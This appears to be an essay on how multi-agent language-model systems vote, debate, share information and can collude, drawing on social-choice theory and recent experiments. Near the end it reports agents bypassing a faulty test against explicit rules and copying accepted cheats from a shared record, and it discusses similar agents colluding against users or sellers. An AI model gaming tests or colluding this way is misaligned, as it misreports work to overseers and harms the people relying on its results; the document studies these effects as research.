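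By the same arithmetic, a majority vote between two answers is less accurate than a single voter if each voter is usually wrong. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.247. With more than two answers, voting can improve accuracy even if each voter is right less than half the time. Suppose there are four answers, and each voter picks the right one with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.2. Three voters who break ties at random are then right with probability 0.448, because the wrong votes are often split between different answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough group of independent agents almost always picks the right answer if each agent is even slightly more likely to give that answer than any other answer.

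Condorcet assumed that people vote for the answer they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that jurors who want the right verdict may vote against their own evidence under a unanimity rule. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each of three jurors has evidence that points the right way with probability 0.7. Conviction requires three guilty votes, so a juror's vote matters only if the other two vote guilty. If those two are following their evidence, the odds of guilt are 49 to 9 before she considers her own. If hers points to innocence, the odds fall to 7 to 3, which still favours guilt, so she does better to vote guilty.

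If jurors with evidence of innocence always voted guilty, the votes would carry no information. In the symmetric equilibrium, such a juror votes guilty 31% of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Convicts the innocent | Acquits the guilty | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, honest | 21.6% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Unanimity of three, honest | 2.7% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| Unanimity of three, strategic | 14.1% | 49.9% | 68.0% |
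| Unanimity of twelve, strategic | 20.7% | 47.8% | 65.8% |

Three strategic jurors under unanimity do slightly worse than one juror deciding alone. Adding jurors makes them more likely to convict an innocent defendant, even though a unanimity rule is meant to make that less likely. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found this kind of strategic voting among people in juries of three and six. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict when their own evidence favoured innocence.

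A designer creates the same structure by telling three agents to restart a database only if all of them agree. Language models may not reason about when their vote matters, though, since even recent ones have trouble working out what other bidders know in an auction.

Talking before the vote can solve the jurors' problem. If they all want the same verdict and reveal their evidence, they all know how it divides, so they vote alike and are right 78.4% of the time under either majority or unanimity rule. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium once jurors can communicate, or once a split vote leads to a mistrial. When jurors vote honestly under these conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

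### When talk makes voting rules equivalent

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) studies *n* voters who choose between two options and may disagree even when they know all the facts. The second option wins if at least *r* of them vote for it. The paper proves that if the voters can talk freely beforehand, every rule from *r* = 2 to *r* = *n* − 1 has the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The two unanimity rules, *r* = 1 and *r* = *n*, have no equilibrium outcomes outside this set and sometimes have fewer.

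In one example, four jurors each have evidence that is right three times out of four. The first two favor conviction if the probability of guilt is above 2/5, and the other two only if it is above 3/5. When two votes are enough to convict, there is an equilibrium in which the first three jurors vote according to their evidence and the fourth always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts whenever at least two of the first three have evidence of guilt.

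If conviction requires three votes, this outcome is not an equilibrium without discussion. The fourth juror would always have to vote guilty to keep the outcome the same. But if her evidence points to innocence, her vote matters only when the four pieces of evidence split two against two. The probability of guilt is then 1/2, which is too low for her to want a conviction.

If jurors can talk before voting, they can report their evidence to a mediator, who recommends the same vote to everyone. The mediator recommends conviction if at least two of the first three jurors report evidence of guilt, and acquittal otherwise. If all the others follow the recommendation, one juror who ignores it can't change the verdict, whether the rule requires two votes or three. Jurors can therefore influence the verdict only through their reports, and their incentive to report honestly doesn't depend on the voting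 rule. This argument fails under unanimity because a single juror can block the verdict.

The theorem requires at least three voters and a finite number of types. Types may be correlated in any way, and payoffs may depend on the types and the outcome but not on the messages or on who voted for what. The equilibria are *sequential*, meaning that each choice must be optimal at every point the discussion might reach. Voters need no mediator, because one round of public announcements is enough to achieve every outcome in the set. Gerardi and Yariv extend the result to more than two options and to any rule under which no single voter can veto an option, such as plurality voting.

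The theorem compares the full sets of outcomes possible in equilibrium, and groups with different rules may settle on different equilibria from the same set. A designer therefore can't assume that every rule will give the same result. Some of these equilibria are also implausible. Suppose nine of twelve jurors want to acquit and three want to convict, whatever the evidence. Under every rule from *r* = 2 to *r* = 11, a unanimous vote to convict is an equilibrium, because no juror can change the verdict alone.

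In *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002) assume that people vote as though their vote might decide the outcome. If four of seven voters prefer *x* to *y* and the other three prefer *y* to *x*, whatever they hear, then *x* wins when it needs four votes and loses when it needs five, and discussion cannot change the result. The paper also studies a committee of three whose members each have a private bias and may have noisy evidence about the common good. With debate, majority rule has equilibria in which the committee makes no mistakes given its combined evidence, but unanimity has no such equilibria. Debate under unanimity can also cause mistakes that the committee would not have made without debate.

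Gerardi and Yariv show that their equivalence still holds when voters vote sensibly, provided that no voter is a blind partisan. For each option, there must be information the other voters could hold that would make a voter prefer it whatever her own evidence says, and her own evidence must sometimes matter too. The agent that always wants to blame the network fails the first condition. The theorem also assumes that voters interpret every message correctly. Kaesberg and colleagues found differences of many percentage points between decision rules after a discussion, but this does not contradict the theorem, because nothing suggests that their agents reasoned that well.

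### Debate on questions that every agent can see

In most experiments on debate, all the agents receive the same question and none has private evidence. Choi and colleagues measured what discussion adds in this setting by counting the votes before the debate began. They used five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions, on subjects ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine. The table shows average accuracy in percent. In open debate each agent sees all the others' answers, in sparse debate it sees only some of them, and in centralised debate one agent combines the answers each round.

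| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Open debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Open debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, five rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Centralised debate, five rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

The vote had the best average for both models, and longer debates usually did worse than shorter ones. But with Qwen, the vote's advantage came from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and two rounds of open debate scored 76%. Without the arithmetic questions, the vote would have averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote would still have led, 69.7% to 67.2%. When the Qwen agents had different personas, debate did better in one case, scoring 84.2% on medical questions against 82.4% for the vote.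 With the same change, debate was well behind on school mathematics.

*Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit. It tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks, and none consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even when the debate systems used more computation.

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After seeing the group's five answers, including its own, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. If the other agents hold the same belief, it can expect to see three right answers and two wrong ones, which would bring the weights to 6 and 4 and leave the probability at 3/5. The probability rises to 8/10 if all five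 answers happen to be right and falls to 4/10 if only one is, but on average it doesn't change.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Under the theorem, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if the average belief of the agent and its neighbours equals the agent's own belief. Identical agents that all see one another satisfy this condition, so by this reasoning debate does not change their accuracy on average.

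The result depends heavily on how the agents learn. In the model, they count answers without judging the reasoning behind them, so a clear proof has no more influence than a lucky guess. An agent that could spot mistakes would give wrong answers less weight, and its belief in the right one would tend to rise. Choi and colleagues illustrate this by fixing an agent's answer as soon as it is right, which a real system couldn't do without knowing the solution. With Qwen agents, average accuracy after five rounds of open debate was 82.9% with this change, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debate. They also tested two methods that don't require the solution. Accuracy was 75.2% when agents kept any answer that matched the last majority, and 75.8% when they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both methods improved on ordinary debate but scored below the plain vote, which reached 76.9%.

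Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when it leaves each voter's accuracy unchanged. If three of Condorcet's voters are each independently right with probability 0.7, their majority is right with probability 0.784. If they all copy one randomly chosen member after talking, each is still right with probability 0.7, but the majority's probability falls to 0.7 because the votes are no longer independent. If they all copy the majority instead, each voter's probability rises to 0.784 and the group's stays the same. An improvement in the average agent's accuracy after debate is therefore weak evidence that the group decides better.

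Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed almost level from round to round, as the model predicts. Arithmetic with Qwen looks like an exception. After three rounds of open debate, the group scored 67%, compared with 81.4% for a single agent, so the debate probably made the answers worse.

### When each agent knows something different

Since 1985 social psychologists have used *hidden-profile* tasks to study how groups pool information. Each member receives shared facts that favour a wrong option, plus some facts that nobody else has. Only the combined facts point to the right option. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built 65 such tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

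In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. All of them know that West City has hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has a school with little privacy. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, but there is also a driveway. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a large fire has blocked the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but no agent can work this out alone. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

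Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best group, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for one agent with all the facts. Groups of GPT-5-Nano agents were no more accurate after discussion than before it. Larger models, and models that did better alone, were not reliably better in a group.

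People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, human groups' accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

Li and colleagues then changed the procedure to find out whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them. In the first version, every agent had to reveal everything it knew in its first message. In the second, a secretary summarised what the agents had disclosed. In the third, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. The table shows accuracy in percent on 18 tasks.

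| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Secretary | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Reveal everything first | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but in free discussion they mostly repeated what everyone knew and agreed too early. The most successful models said when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew. For GPT-4.1, prompting agents to share all their information was less effective than forcing them to disclose it. On three tasks, the prompt raised accuracy only to 46.7%, and a warning that agents might have different information raised it to 36.7%.

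Even with more rounds of discussion, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same three tasks peaked at only 23.3%, after 15 rounds, and fell to 13.3% after 20. Telling one of the four agents to dissent doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so designers can't count on a dissenter to help.

These percentages come from unusually difficult problems. Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those on which GPT-4.1 scored at most 20% with partial information and at least 80% with all of it. The gains from the new procedures may also usually be smaller than those in the table, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% in free discussion over all 65 tasks but only 17.3% on the 18 shown there.

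A vote doesn't help in a hidden profile, because the shared facts lead every agent towards the same wrong option. If each agent is independently right with probability 0.1, a majority of three is right with probability 0.028. When every agent reads the same ordinary question, many of their mistakes are slips that vary from one attempt to the next, and a vote cancels some of them. The martingale argument doesn't apply to a hidden profile, because it covers agents that exchange answers, and here they can exchange facts. The other agents learn far more from hearing that the dam is about to release water than from seeing a vote for North Hill.

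Rewards might not get agents to share such facts. Under a market scoring rule, the news about the dam may hardly change the forecast until another agent mentions the height of the river, so the first agent to speak could earn very little and the second could collect most of the reward.

### What makes agents conform

Discussion can help even when every agent has the same information, if a good argument is easier to recognise than to find. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested groups of agents on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. They first proposed a full solution. They then debated one character at a time, revised their answers after each debate, and took a majority vote on every role.

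| Fully correct solutions | Four characters | Six characters | Eight characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent, before debate | 35.3% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Group vote, before debate | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Average agent, after debate | 77.1% | 55.6% | 44.9% |
| Group vote, after debate | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |

The first vote did worse than the average agent. The standard team combined a strong, a middling and a weak model, so a good solution probably often lost the vote to two poor ones. Debate gave the strong model a chance to persuade the others, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member limits what a team can achieve. A designer who knows which model is strongest might do as well by asking it alone.

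Two features of the experiment make the benefit of debate hard to measure. First, when the agents reached no consensus on a role, a supervisor model, such as GPT-5, settled it. This can't explain why the individual agents improved. Second, the agents had many more chances to think than in their first attempt, which could explain it. A fairer test would let each agent go through the characters one by one without hearing from anyone else.

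The outcome of discussion depended heavily on the starting majority. Agents that began in a correct majority were still right after the round more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini agents in 30.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents in one team did so in only 3.6%. Groups did better when they started without a clear majority. Showing the agents one another's confidence, changing the order of discussion and adding a second pass had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

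Conformity might be reasonable if the other agents know better. To rule this out, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, used five copies of one model, so no agent's answer deserved more trust than another's on average. They showed each agent the answer of a single peer and, when the two disagreed, recorded how often the agent adopted the peer's answer or kept its own.

On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. When the researchers removed the labels that told the agent which answer was its own, the figures became 51.2% and 48.8%. The labels made agents favour their peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. In the other two, both with Mistral-7B, the labels made agents more likely to keep their own answer.

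When one of two such agents is right, the wrong one may correct itself and the right one may give up its answer. Debate improves their average accuracy only if corrections are more common. On the medical questions, removing the labels made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3% less likely to give up a right answer and only 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong one. Removing labels is free and requires no training. It makes less sense when agents differ in ability, because they then have good reason to listen to an agent they know has better tools or records.

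A designer can also cause conformity by accident when describing the group in a prompt. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the debate procedure fixed and added a positive or negative description of how much the agents like one another, how far they trust one another's statements, or how readily they respond to one another's proposals.

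The third kind of description had the clearest effect. Three different open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, answered 1,000 hard multiple-choice questions, and the table covers the questions on which they initially disagreed.

| How the debate ended | Negative relations | Positive relations |
|---|---|---|
| All agree on the right answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| All agree on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |
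| No unanimous answer | 66.2% | 23.1% |

Agents with positive relations agreed more than twice as often, but a smaller share of their agreements was correct (58.4%, down from 66.9%). A designer who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the friendlier group more, even though its agreements were less often correct.

Accuracy was usually highest when the prompt didn't describe the relations between agents. Across two teams, two sets of questions with known answers and three kinds of relation, describing the relations as positive lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons with a prompt that left them out. Even describing them all as neutral lowered accuracy in all 12. Positive relations are more useful where agreement is valuable in itself. In the GovSim fishing simulation, groups with positive relations generally preserved the fish stock better than groups with negative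 ones.

### When talk should help

Discussion has the most to offer on questions that the agents find difficult, because a vote fails more often on them. If three agents are independent and each is right with probability *p*, two-to-one majorities for the right answer are *p*/(1 − *p*) times as common as two-to-one majorities for a wrong one. At *p* = 0.7, discussion therefore helps only if it is more than 2.33 times as likely to reverse a wrong majority as a right one. At *p* = 0.9, it has to be more than nine times as likely.

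In Shen and colleagues' open-weight team with positive relations, 4.8% of wrong two-to-one majorities ended in agreement on the right answer, and 1.9% of right ones ended in agreement on a wrong answer. The ratio of about 2.5 would be just enough for discussion to improve on a vote among independent agents at *p* = 0.7. With negative relations the ratio was only 1.6. Both ratios are based on a small number of reversals, so the true values could be quite different.

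The ratio should be high when agents can check what they hear. For example, they can check whether a step in a logic puzzle follows, and a line from a log is better evidence than an opinion about the logs. The ratio should also be high when an agent in the minority has information that the others lack, provided the procedure makes it share that information. When agents can't check each other's claims and have no private information, an agent that hears two others disagree with it learns little more than the vote count, which a program can compute without any discussion.

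A designer can tell which situation applies by having every agent record an answer and its supporting evidence before seeing anyone else's. The program counts these first answers and, on a sample of questions with known solutions, also has the agents discuss and vote again. If the second vote is no better, the designer can skip the discussion. If it is better, the agents should exchange facts before conclusions, and copies of the same model should see earlier answers without names. Discussion may be worthwhile only where the first answers or the evidence differ.

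A vote taken after discussion should also have to beat a vote without discussion that uses the same number of answers. Two rounds of debate among five agents produce fifteen answers, counting their initial answers. If voters are independent and each is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.837 among five voters and 0.950 among fifteen. Real agents would gain less from the extra votes, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

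## What happens when agents share a model or act together?

When copies of one model make the same mistakes, they make a vote less reliable, even if every copy is honest. Copies may also act alike when the designer is relying on them to compete or check one another. Most mechanism guarantees don't cover either case, because they only compare what an agent gets by following the rules with what it gets by breaking them alone.

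### Gains from departing together

The three farmers who valued a drain at 6, 5 and 4 had no reason to misreport alone, since each paid the drain's cost of 12 minus the values the other two reported. But if the first two agree to report 8 each, the first pays 12 − (8 + 4) = 0, and so does the second. The third also pays nothing, so whoever covers the shortfall must supply the full 12 instead of 6. By reporting 16 each, the pair could obtain a drain that costs 20, although it is worth only 15 to the three farmers combined.

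Neither farmer has a reason to break this agreement, since one who went back to an honest report would still pay nothing. Other agreements can give agents a reason to break them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents get 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate. Both gain by switching to cooperation together, but each could then get 3 by defecting alone.

In 1987 the economists Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston built this difference into a definition. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group of agents can make a stable joint change of strategy that benefits all its members. A joint change is stable if no smaller group within the first would gain from a further change that is itself stable. Mutual defection is coalition-proof, but honest reporting about the drain is not. Robert Aumann's older notion of *strong equilibrium* is stricter because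 it rules out any joint change that benefits all of a group's members, stable or not, so mutual defection fails it too.

### Agreeing on an uninformative report

Peer prediction, which scores an agent by how well its report predicts another agent's, can also fail the coalition test. Suppose two agents label answers as right or wrong. Half the answers are right, and each agent independently judges any answer correctly with probability 0.8. Two honest agents agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the designer treats each label as a 0.68 forecast that the peer's label will match. Under the Brier score, an agent gets 1 − 0.32² = 0.898 if the labels match and 1 − 0.68² = 0.538 if they don't.

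Honest agents get 0.782 each on average. If both label every answer "right", they get 0.898 every time, and neither gains if it alone changes its labels. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports don't depend on what the agents observed. Both agents get more in it than they do by being honest, so the honest equilibrium isn't coalition-proof.

The usual fix is to compare reports across several tasks, as the determinant payment of Chen and colleagues does. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a simpler version in 2013. An agent gains 1 if its label for an answer matches the peer's label for the same answer, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's label for a different answer. Honest agents match with probability 0.68 in the first comparison and 0.50 in the second, so they expect 0.18. Agents that always answer "right" match in both comparisons and get 0. Always answering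 "right" is still an equilibrium, because an agent can't earn more than 0 against a peer whose label never varies, but the agents no longer have a reason to prefer it.

In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues called a score with this kind of guarantee *informed truthful*. Such a score is at least as high under honesty as under any other combination of strategies, and strictly higher than under any combination that ignores what the agents observed. Other strategies can tie with honesty, for example when both agents reverse every label. The table compares the two scores for each agent.

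| How both agents label the answers | Peer prediction | Comparison across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.782 | 0.18 |
| Always "right" | 0.898 | 0 |
| The opposite of what they believe | 0.782 | 0.18 |
| "Right" if the answer is long | 0.898 | 0.50 |

In the last row, half of the answers are long and length is unrelated to correctness. The row shows a gap in the guarantee, which covers only agents that observe nothing about an answer except their own noisy judgment of it. Agents that can also see the length do better by sorting answers by length, because their reports then always match on the same answer and match on two different answers only half of the time.

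Two people would have to arrange such a convention, but two copies of a model that both find long answers convincing would follow it without any arrangement. The designer would see the same labels in both cases but would need different remedies. A reward may break up an arrangement if the agents respond to rewards, but it can't correct a mistake that neither agent knows it is making.

### How shared errors shrink a vote

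If *n* votes each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average has variance *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*, compared with *σ*²/*n* for independent votes. The average is therefore only as precise as the average of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, three votes are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, nine to 1.8 and 101 to 1.98. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

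The formula describes how much the average vote fluctuates, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) cautions that this doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time. On half of the questions all agents copy a single vote, and on the rest they vote independently. The correlation is again 0.5, but the majority vote of eleven agents is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.922 = 0.811. Two independent voters who break ties at random would be right only 70% of the time.

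Measurements on language models suggest that the loss is large in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Kohli treated the answer given by most of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

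Sampling the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review, and found that a majority of three runs of one model did almost no better than a single run. They assumed that hidden scores lie behind the votes and estimated the correlation between those scores, which tends to be higher than the correlation between the votes. For repeated runs of one model, the median correlation between scores was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. For open-weight models from different families, the average was about 0.6. By their formula, if each member is right 80% of the time and this correlation is 0.6, a majority of infinitely many members would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

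Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different developers.

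*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case, using daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying it at least 95% of the time. They were therefore nearly always right or wrong together, and by the formula they were worth 1.03 voters. The data cover only 24 large companies over nine months.

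### Does mixing models help?

Pairing models from different families reduces the correlation between their errors, but the benefit can be small. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied true-or-false judgments read from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With one method of reading them, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

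This is less surprising given how the errors combine. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.20, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering *p* to 0.17 reduces it to 8.0%. A designer who gives up a few points of accuracy to use a model from another family may therefore gain nothing.

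A designer without an answer key can catch some shared errors by asking models about opposite claims. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they have at least one error in common. Gorbett and colleagues use how often this happens as a guaranteed minimum for shared error. The check misses models that consistently get the comparison backwards.

Pairwise correlation is also a poor guide to how often every model fails at once. Suppose three agents are each wrong half of the time and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If the number of wrong agents is always odd, one agent errs on three quarters of the questions and all three err on the other quarter, so the majority is right 75% of the time. If the number is always even, the three never all err, but the majority is right only 25% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen,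 2026) tested 67 models on 330 math problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). No procedure that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on that set. A discussion could have done so if it produced an answer that no model started with, as happened in some of Du and colleagues' debates.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose two faults were equally likely beforehand and three agents, each right 80% of the time, all blame fault A. The odds on A are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 if the agents' errors are independent, but only 4 to 1 if the agents always give the same answer, because the second and third then add no information.

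Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, extend this point to debates that end in agreement. They start from Aumann's 1976 theorem that agents who begin with the same beliefs must have equal estimates once their current estimates are common knowledge. Later work showed that such agents reach agreement by exchanging estimates for a finite number of rounds, but the agreement need not use all of their information. Copies of a model, or models trained on overlapping data, roughly resemble these agents. They would tend to converge whether or not the answer was true, so their agreement is hardly evidence for it. Chang and Chang call applying the theorem to language models a modelling assumption, and the resemblance is imperfect, since some debates end in disagreement.

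They propose examining what changed the agents' beliefs. One measure is the share of all belief change that coincides with new, checked evidence. If an investigator's belief rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after it reads a log line that another agent found, and from 0.7 to 0.9 after it hears only that everyone agrees, the share is 60%. They also suggest repeating the debate with a different speaking order, and giving the evidence alone to a model that took no part. None of these checks would expose an error that the outside model shares with the agents.

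### Cooperation between similar agents

Similarity can also change what agents choose when their interests conflict. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and not at all at 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model but GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

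In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs and seldom the total, so they don't seem to have been prosocial in the sense of Huang and colleagues. Kundu and colleagues model the reasoning with an equilibrium in which an agent that considers a change expects the other to make the same change with probability *b*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that leaves mutual cooperation then expects a payoff of *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*, which is less than 2 if *b* is above one half. An agent that leaves mutual defection expects 2*b*, which is then more than 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium in which both agents make the same choice when *b* is above one half. At *b* = 0, this is the ordinary definition of equilibrium. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

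The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Some cooperated at high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing dice rolls or coin tosses. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports a related pattern in models that were not given a similarity score. Across 276 pairs of models, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less novelty in their interactions.

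Cooperation of this kind helps a designer who wants the agents' total payoff to be high, as when two firms' agents build software together and neither can verify the other's effort. It hurts a designer who relies on rivalry. In the first-price auction with two bidders whose values lie between 0 and 1, independent bidders offer half their value, and the seller's expected revenue is one third. If each bidder instead expects the other to use whatever fraction it uses itself, both do best with a tiny fraction. At 1% of value, the item still goes to the bidder who values it more, but the seller's expected revenue falls to 0.0067. This does no harm if the designer uses the auction only to assign work, but a designer who needs the revenue or the information about values would lose nearly all of it.

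Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, though they didn't test auctions. Firms run by language models have already divided a simulated market among themselves without exchanging messages.

Zero-sum debate is better protected against collusion, because the debaters cannot both raise their scores by working together. That protection ends if both also gain from something outside the score, such as a shorter debate.

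### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can influence one another's conduct even when none of them gains from what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Vaid measured how often agents broke the rule against bypassing tests and passed the faulty one. In team conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The rates below come from several experiments on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

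| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a cheat that the system accepted | 94% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat, then a note that an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Rejecting the cheats therefore did not stop other agents from copying them.

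Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as permission to cheat. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without that sentence. Agents may also learn a method from the record that they wouldn't have found themselves, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. Both effects probably contribute. In mechanism design terms, the written rule forbade cheating but the outcome function rewarded it, and agents could learn from the record which of the two the system applied.

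A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When the team chat included a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% cheated if it was labeled "accepted".

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time when they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time otherwise. Part of that difference may reflect rounds or problems that made cheating more likely for everyone, because the experiment assigned only the planted cheater. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

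Cheating didn't spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other OpenAI models and two small open models cheated more after seeing one.

### Rules that consider one agent at a time

A designer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would expect about 7% of agents to cheat. Suppose 16 such agents share a record, each cheats in the first round with probability 0.07, and the system accepts every cheat. The chance that at least one agent cheats in that round is 1 − 0.93¹⁶ = 69%. If 94% of agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat and 4% otherwise, the expected rate in the next round is about 66%. Cheating rates grow in this way whenever agents can see each other's accepted work, so the designer has to test the whole group with its shared record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests,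 and letting warnings reach the team before acceptance. It is still unknown whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

Fines that deter single agents may also fail against a group that breaks the rules together. The designer may not have to raise the fine, because coalition-proofness only requires that some member of the group gain by breaking the group's agreement. Competition authorities use this idea when they offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

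This remedy can fail when agents are similar. Suppose two colluding agents get 2 each if both stay silent, an agent that reports the other gets 3, and both get 1 if both report. An agent reports if it regards the other's choice as independent of its own, but stays silent if it thinks its copy is likely enough to make the same choice, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Coalition-proofness assumes that members of a group can betray one another independently, which copies may not believe.

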